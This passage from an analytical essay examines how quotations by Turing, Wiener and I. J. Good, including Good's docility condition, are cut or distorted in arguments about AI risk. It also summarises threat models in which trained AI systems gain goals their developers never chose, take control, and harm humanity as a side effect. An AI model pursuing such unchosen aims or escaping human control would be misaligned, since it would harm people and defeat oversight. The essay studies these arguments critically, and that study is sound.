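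The chapter's summary of the rest is less exact. It describes a self-improving machine that "could eventually surpass humanity in its intelligence", but the machine in the quotation just above surpasses every human from the start. It also says that Good "first posited" the idea in 1965, six years after he described it in his lecture. Bostrom wrote more cautiously that Good "might have been the first".

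In a history, a quotation is evidence of what somebody thought at the time, and Good's paragraph is strong evidence of that. Muehlhauser cautions in his timeline of the subject that such ideas changed gradually as people passed them on, rather than coming suddenly to "a Few Great Men", and Good's term has kept changing in the same way.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky began his 2013 study of the intelligence explosion with Good's paragraph. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers. The book's argument doesn't depend on Good, Turing or Wiener.

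A *Book Review* by a sympathetic reader emphasizes that the book is about superintelligence, not the harm that current AI systems do. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. According to The Spectator, they say that companies grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that nobody understands their inner workings or knows exactly how to get them to do what people want. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people came to want many other things, and some use contraception. Similarly, an AI system might come out of training with aims its developers never chose. If it doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, Soares says, "we tend to die as a side effect".

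Wiener worried that people would put the wrong purpose into a machine, as the owner of his bottle factory did. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related but worse problem, in which developers can't reliably put any purpose into the machine. On their account, Wiener's advice to be "quite sure" of the purpose comes too early. If they are right, nobody yet knows how to make a machine that would meet Good's docility condition either.

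Readers can dispute each step. They might doubt that training resembles evolution closely enough, since developers can inspect a system and retrain it, while natural selection had no aim and involved no checking. They might also think that a system could end up caring about people somewhat, and that this might be enough for people to survive. Good's authority would not help with either objection, because he had never seen a system trained in this way.

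The book also has a long online supplement. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the book "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument", and that the supplement answers common questions and gives background. By that description, a quotation that appeared only in the supplement would not be a premise of the core argument.

Other popular writers have also written about AI risk without quoting Turing, Wiener or Good. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan asked, "What happens when smart machines are able to manufacture smarter machines?" A web page of quotations, *Intelligence explosion*, includes the question along with Good's 1959 version of the idea. Sagan's machines need only be "smart", and he leaves open the question that Good answered. Any worry the question causes a reader comes from what it describes.

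### The same men as a source of hope

Before he saw the 1998 text, Barrat had grouped Good with optimists such as Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*. This is understandable, because Good's paragraph reads as a plain promise when the docility condition is left out. In his paraphrase of the shortened version, Barrat calls the invention of smarter-than-human machines a "beneficial milestone" and says the machines would meet all of man's needs.

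Scientific American's 2013 review, *Our Final Invention*, welcomed Barrat's book as a counterpoint to Kurzweil, who acknowledged the risks of AI but in a tone the reviewer found "dangerously optimistic". Good's paragraph could have appeared unchanged in either man's book.

The chip company Graphcore took the hopeful reading of Good further than any author. In 2022 it was planning a $600 million computer, named after Good, as a first step towards his ultraintelligent machine. In an article about his ideas, the company calls his comments on training machines "prescient" and says that he was "well placed to make these arguments" because of his work on Enigma and Colossus. People who quote Good as a warning often cite the same wartime record. His codebreaking shows that he understood early computers, but it doesn't favour either reading.

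Graphcore's computer was supposed to run programs with up to 500 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Good defined his machine by comparing its abilities with people's, and a very large network might still not meet that definition. Like Tegmark's gloss, the optimists' use of Good's term applies it to a smaller achievement than the one he described.

Optimists about AI have also drawn on Wiener. *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection of essays about AI, took his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. In his chapter, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of runaway AI are exaggerated, says that Wiener's book celebrated the intellectual achievement of explaining intelligence in terms of information, computation and control. Pinker says that Wiener, Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann all contributed to this achievement.

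Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this. Their argument, like Pinker's, depends on the premise that intelligence is a matter of processing information, which means a machine can have it. The dispute is about what goals such a machine would have, and the theory doesn't settle that.

### Whether more room means fuller quotation

Most books that quote Good's paragraph quote it more fully than testimony does. This might be expected, since the length of the docility condition, 16 words, matters in a five-minute speech but not in a book.

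| Book | Material from the three men | Docility condition | Where it stands | Would the argument survive without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* (2013) | Good's paragraph, his first sentence and the 1998 text | Cut, then restored | Chapter on the intelligence explosion | Mostly, but Barrat's account of Good would not |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Good's paragraph | Kept | Origin of the idea | Yes |
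| *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) | Good's paragraph | Kept | History chapter | Yes, though the history would have a gap |
| *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | Good's term | Not part of the term | Title and three chapter headings | Yes, under another title |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | None that the core argument needs | Not needed | Not a premise | Yes |

The length of a work only partly explains these cuts. Aschenbrenner omitted the condition from an essay of more than 160 pages and Chalmers omitted it from a long philosophical article, while Tegmark kept it in a magazine piece. Russell kept most of Turing's qualifiers in his written testimony and dropped them only when speaking.

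Whether writers include Good's condition about keeping the machine under control seems to depend more on what they are discussing at that point. Aschenbrenner and Chalmers quoted Good to introduce the intelligence explosion and stopped just before the condition. Tegmark and Barrat each included it when they turned to how the machine might help or harm people.

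## What an old expert remark can support

A speaker can quote Good's whole paragraph, including the condition that the machine be docile, and still use it to support a claim it doesn't establish. People who quote Turing, Wiener and Good usually want to establish one of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example | Does the quotation supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
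| The worry is old | A dated, authentic text | Wilks's lecture, which traces artificial superintelligence to Good and Turing | Yes |
| Serious scientists held it | The remark in context, and the author's standing | The *International AI Safety Report*, which names all three men | Yes for Wiener and Good; scholars disagree about Turing |
| The reasoning is sound | Premises people can check, and steps that follow from them | Tegmark's use of Good as a "simple counterargument" | Partly for Good, hardly for Turing |
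| Present or near systems are dangerous | Tests of those systems, and facts about how people use them | Russell's Senate testimony | No |

Wilks quoted Turing's BBC talk only to show that the idea was old. His version joins "This new danger" directly to "is certainly something which can give us anxiety", with no ellipsis, and so omits Turing's doubt about whether the danger would come at all. The omission hardly matters for Wilks's purpose, but it would be serious in an argument that the danger is near.

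In his opening statement, Russell used Turing's remark to show that people had known about the problem for a long time. But he had just told the senators that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon, so they could easily have taken the remark as evidence about the machines of 2023.

### Walton's questions

An appeal to expert opinion argues that a claim is credible because a qualified person asserted it. Logic textbooks long treated such appeals as a fallacy, but the philosopher Douglas Walton thought many were reasonable if people accepted the conclusion only provisionally. In *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, Godden and Walton (2006) set out the form of the argument: a source is an expert in a subject, the source asserts something within that subject, and therefore the assertion is true. They pair it with six questions, and if the person making the argument cannot answer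 one of them, the argument fails, at least for the time being.

| Question | Turing | Wiener | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise: is he a credible expert? | Yes, on computation | Yes, on control and feedback | Yes, on statistics and early computing |
| Field: does the claim belong to his field? | What machines can do, yes; who would end up in charge, no | Yes | Machine design, partly; human survival, no |
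| Opinion: what did he assert? | If people build thinking machines, they should expect them to take control at some stage | If people cannot stop a machine in time, they had better be sure of its purpose | An ultraintelligent machine would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion |
| Trustworthiness: is he personally reliable? | Probably, though he was partly joking | Probably, though Samuel thought him obsessed | Probably, though he liked to be playful |
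| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Some do | Some do; Samuel did not | Some do; Chalmers leaves several steps open |
| Evidence: what did he base it on? | Three premises and a novel | Checkers programs and an argument about reaction times | A definition and an inference from it |

Godden and Walton divide the questions into smaller ones. Under "opinion", they ask whether somebody could have left out "important qualifications", as Russell did with Turing in his spoken testimony and Aschenbrenner did with Good in his epigraph. Under "field", they ask whether the expert is up to date if the subject changes quickly. None of the three men is up to date. Good outlived the other two by decades but died thirteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none of them saw a system that had learned from a large part of the internet and could discuss nearly anything.

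Some experts of the time also disagreed with Turing and Wiener. In his 1950 paper, Turing quotes the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had declared the year before that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The mathematician Douglas Hartree left open whether anyone could build equipment that would "think for itself". Both were discussing whether machines could think, and later developments have supported Turing more than Jefferson on that question. Samuel rejected Wiener's argument about the dangers of machines within months of its publication.

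According to Walton's *On a razor's edge*, a person who cites an expert must be ready to say what the expert's opinion rests on, and the argument fails if they can't. A critic who objects that other experts disagree, or that this one is unreliable, has to support the objection. A campaigner who quotes Turing on machines taking control must therefore be able to explain why they would. If a critic replies that other experts disagreed, citing Samuel is enough to support the objection.

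In practice, audiences seldom question an authority. Walton describes a halo effect, in which people give an authority too much credit and feel presumptuous if they raise doubts. Russell introduced Turing to the senators as the founder of computer science, and few politicians would want to contradict someone with that title. In court, the opposing lawyer could cross-examine the expert, but no senator even asked Russell what Turing meant.

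Some philosophers trust experts less than Walton did. Walton reports that Moti Mizrahi considers "an expert says so" always a weak argument, citing studies in which experts were only slightly more accurate than chance. That seems too sweeping for subjects such as medicine, where people can check many expert opinions against results, but it is more reasonable for opinions about the distant future of machines.

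### Their record as forecasters

Turing's predictions would carry more weight if he had a good record of making them. In 1950 he wrote that in "about fifty years' time" people would be able to program a computer to hold a typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. No computer could do so reliably in 2000. Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that AI had reached Turing's milestone. If it did so around then, it took about 73 years rather than the 50 Turing expected.

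Turing was more accurate about hardware. He thought the computer would need storage for about a billion binary digits, when the Manchester machine had about 165,000, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer had that much. But the kind of system that eventually succeeded needed more storage.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". They couldn't in 2000, and the claim is still disputed. That prediction was too optimistic, but his 1952 estimate that a machine would need a century or more to pass a test with no questions barred now looks too long.

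Good wrote in the conclusions to his 1965 chapter that it was "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine and that it would be the last invention people need make. The probability covers both claims together, so he must have thought the first at least as likely on its own, but nobody built such a machine.

SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an anonymous web page that tracks such forecasts, lists this one as incorrect. It also cuts the sentence short, putting a full stop after "will be built". The verdict is fair about the date, but a forecaster who calls something "more probable than not" may think it only slightly more than 50% likely, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. Good's later guess of about 1993 or 1994 was also wrong, which makes his record somewhat worse.

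Friends of Wiener who worked on chess programs believed that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years. Wiener wrote that, "Not being a chess expert", he would not venture a prediction. His friends were right, but only just, as a computer called Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983. Wiener's restraint speaks well of his honesty, but it leaves no way to tell whether he was good at predicting dates.

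Predicted dates for the arrival of AI are often wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports no visible difference between experts and non-experts at predicting when AI will arrive. It also compares the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticized the field. By any reasonable measure at the time, the scientists should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable than they were.

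Armstrong and colleagues distinguish predictions of dates from conditional predictions of what will follow if somebody builds a certain kind of machine. Turing's remark about control and Good's about the intelligence explosion are both conditional. Their condition hasn't been met, so a missed date doesn't refute them, but nothing has confirmed them either.

The same paper points out that stating a prediction's assumptions usually makes it weaker and more likely to be true. Restoring "at some stage" and the opening supposition to Turing's remark has this effect, and gives campaigners a less dramatic quotation that is easier to defend.

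### Remarks that now look apt

Nobody quotes Turing to legislators on telepathy, though he took it seriously in his 1950 paper. He considered the objection that people might have extrasensory perception and machines might not, and thought it "quite a strong one" because the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". He suggested putting the players of his imitation game in a "telepathy-proof room". Few scientists today would agree with him about the evidence.

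People pick out old remarks in hindsight, so they tend to keep the ones that now seem wise. Suppose 100 scientists each made ten predictions about machines, and one in ten came true by luck. Somebody who collected only the successes would have about 100 impressive quotations but no evidence that any of the scientists could predict the future.

In his chapter, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which sounds much like the systems that companies build now. In the same sentence, he expected his subassembly theory to explain part of the machine's behaviour, but researchers don't explain neural networks that way today. Quoting only the part about neural circuitry would make him look more far-sighted than he was.

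Critics can be selective too, for instance by listing only the predicted dates that passed without result. It is fairer to assess every prediction in a text. In his 1950 paper, Turing made a very good guess about how people would build thinking machines, which was that they might educate a simple program as they would a child. He was too optimistic about when this would happen, and he made a bad guess about telepathy. He added that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which describes the position of today's AI developers well. This remark is a better warning than his sentence about machines taking control, because he derived it from the way a learning machine works.

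One genuine early text is enough to show that the worry is old, even if advocates quote selectively. But selective quotation undermines the argument that people should believe Turing, Wiener and Good about control because they were right about so much else.

### How qualifiers disappear

Claims can come to be stated with more certainty as people repeat them, and medical research offers a well-documented example. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one belief through 242 papers. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in a disease called inclusion body myositis. Its main support came from four papers by one laboratory. Six other papers, two of them from the same laboratory, contained data that weakened or refuted it. Of the citations to the data in these ten papers, 94%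 went to the four supportive ones.

One supportive paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the muscle. A later paper cited it as stating outright that the deposits come before other damage, though no new experiment had justified dropping the "may". Greenberg calls this transmutation, and names several other distortions that have close parallels in how Turing, Wiener and Good are used.

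| Distortion | What happens | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | People ignore work that conflicts with the claim | Citing Wiener without Samuel's reply |
| Amplification | People repeat the claim without adding evidence | The Center for AI Policy's reprint of Russell's spoken remark |
| Diversion | People cite a source but change its meaning | Tegmark's gloss, which makes Good's machine AGI |
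| Transmutation | A tentative claim becomes a fact through citation | PauseAI's home page, which has Turing's conclusion without the "if" |
| Dead-end citation | The cited source does not contain the claim | Prospect's article, which would send a reader to Turing's 1950 paper for his remark about control |

Greenberg studied how the belief about muscle gained authority, not whether it was true. A claim can spread through bad citation and still be correct, and that includes the claim that machines might take control.

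He suggests that negative results spread poorly because there is nothing exciting to say about them a second time. Qualifiers probably spread poorly for the same reason. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, ends Good's paragraph at "need ever make", as Chalmers and Aschenbrenner do. They may all have stopped there because the sentence sounds complete. But anyone who copies the quotation from one of them also leaves out the docility condition, usually without knowing it.

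Careful writers also credit experts with stronger claims than they made. In a paper about judging predictions, Armstrong and colleagues list "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" as an example and cite Turing. He had predicted only that a computer would fool an average questioner about 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. Their introduction, two pages from the example, does give the 30% figure.

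Repetition can also weaken a claim. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, studied about 3,700 documents behind two popular figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Between 60% and 80% of the citation chains led to no supporting data. Along 9% of the chains, later documents repeated a hedged figure such as "up to 40%" as fact, but along about 8% they added a hedge to a plain figure.

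Tegmark similarly turned Turing's expectation into a "default outcome", which people might change. Speakers probably drop more qualifiers than they add, since a qualifier takes time and makes a warning less striking, but this is a guess. A direct quotation is at least easier to check than an ordinary citation, because anyone with the original can compare the words in a minute without judging a whole paper.

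### What advocates can reply

The quotations refute the charge that technology companies invented the worry as marketing. Good raised "the extermination of the human race" in a lecture in 1959, before anyone sold anything like a modern AI model. Companies can still exploit an old worry, so the date doesn't show whether a particular executive is sincere.

The quotations also answer the complaint that the worry comes only from science fiction, although all three men mentioned fiction. Besides the sorcerer's apprentice, Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it from a factory as consolation for his son's death in the machinery. Even without magic, a request can leave out what a person cares about most. The story makes Wiener's reasoning easier to follow, and readers can then ask whether real machines behave the same way.

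Readers can also judge Good's argument by checking its steps themselves. His reputation then adds nothing to the case, and a speaker might as well present the argument and credit him in passing.

Turing gave his readers much less to examine. He admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views on whether machines could think, the question he knew best. This admission is a good reason to trust his honesty, but also a reason not to treat his opinion as proof.

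An argument may still apply to machines its author never saw. Turing's theory of universal machines covers the powers of digital computers in general, including the ones that run ChatGPT. Good's definition doesn't specify a design, so it applies to any machine that meets it.

This defence works for claims about what machines could do, but less well for claims about what they will do. That depends on how people train them, what aims they end up with, and how much people let them decide. Turing's sentence about control is a claim about what machines will do, and the theory of universal machines does not support it.

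Turing himself had to answer an old expert remark. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions to originate anything", and people were still using the idea against thinking machines a century later. Turing replied that the evidence available to her had not encouraged her to believe a machine could be original. That evidence did not show that later machines, or even the Engine itself, would lack the ability. He also pointed out in a footnote that people who said a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do were using a word that was not in Lovelace's statement.

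Turing's point about the evidence available to Lovelace also applies to him. In 1951 the evidence was a handful of computers that did arithmetic and followed instructions, so his remark about control can't be evidence of how today's systems behave. Wiener warned that people could not transfer to new machines "the assumptions which seemed axiomatic a generation ago". He was criticizing those who felt safe because older machines had been harmless, but his warning applies equally to anyone who extends his conclusions about checkers programs to language models without checking that they hold.

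### From intelligence to control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the step that Turing made with only the word "therefore". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over the world. In their view, people and organizations hand over that power over decades, and most slowly in work where mistakes can do serious harm. They also expect a system that follows instructions too literally, like the one in Wiener's bottle factory example, to fail in minor jobs long before anybody trusts it with important ones.

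Quoting Turing again doesn't answer this, because his paragraph doesn't explain how clever machines would get power. Faster progress in AI research, such as METR found at Anthropic, doesn't fully answer it either, because Narayanan and Kapoor separate what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. An advocate would need evidence about how people behave, such as whether companies skip the minor jobs when a rival is ahead, or whether users stop checking a system that is usually right.

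Turing said that machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon*, where people come to depend on machines little by little. Campaigners cut this reference more often than any other part of his sentence, though it would help them here. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that description of how power changes hands and still deny that it has to end in servitude, since people who hand over power gradually have many chances to stop, and Butler's Erewhonians did stop.
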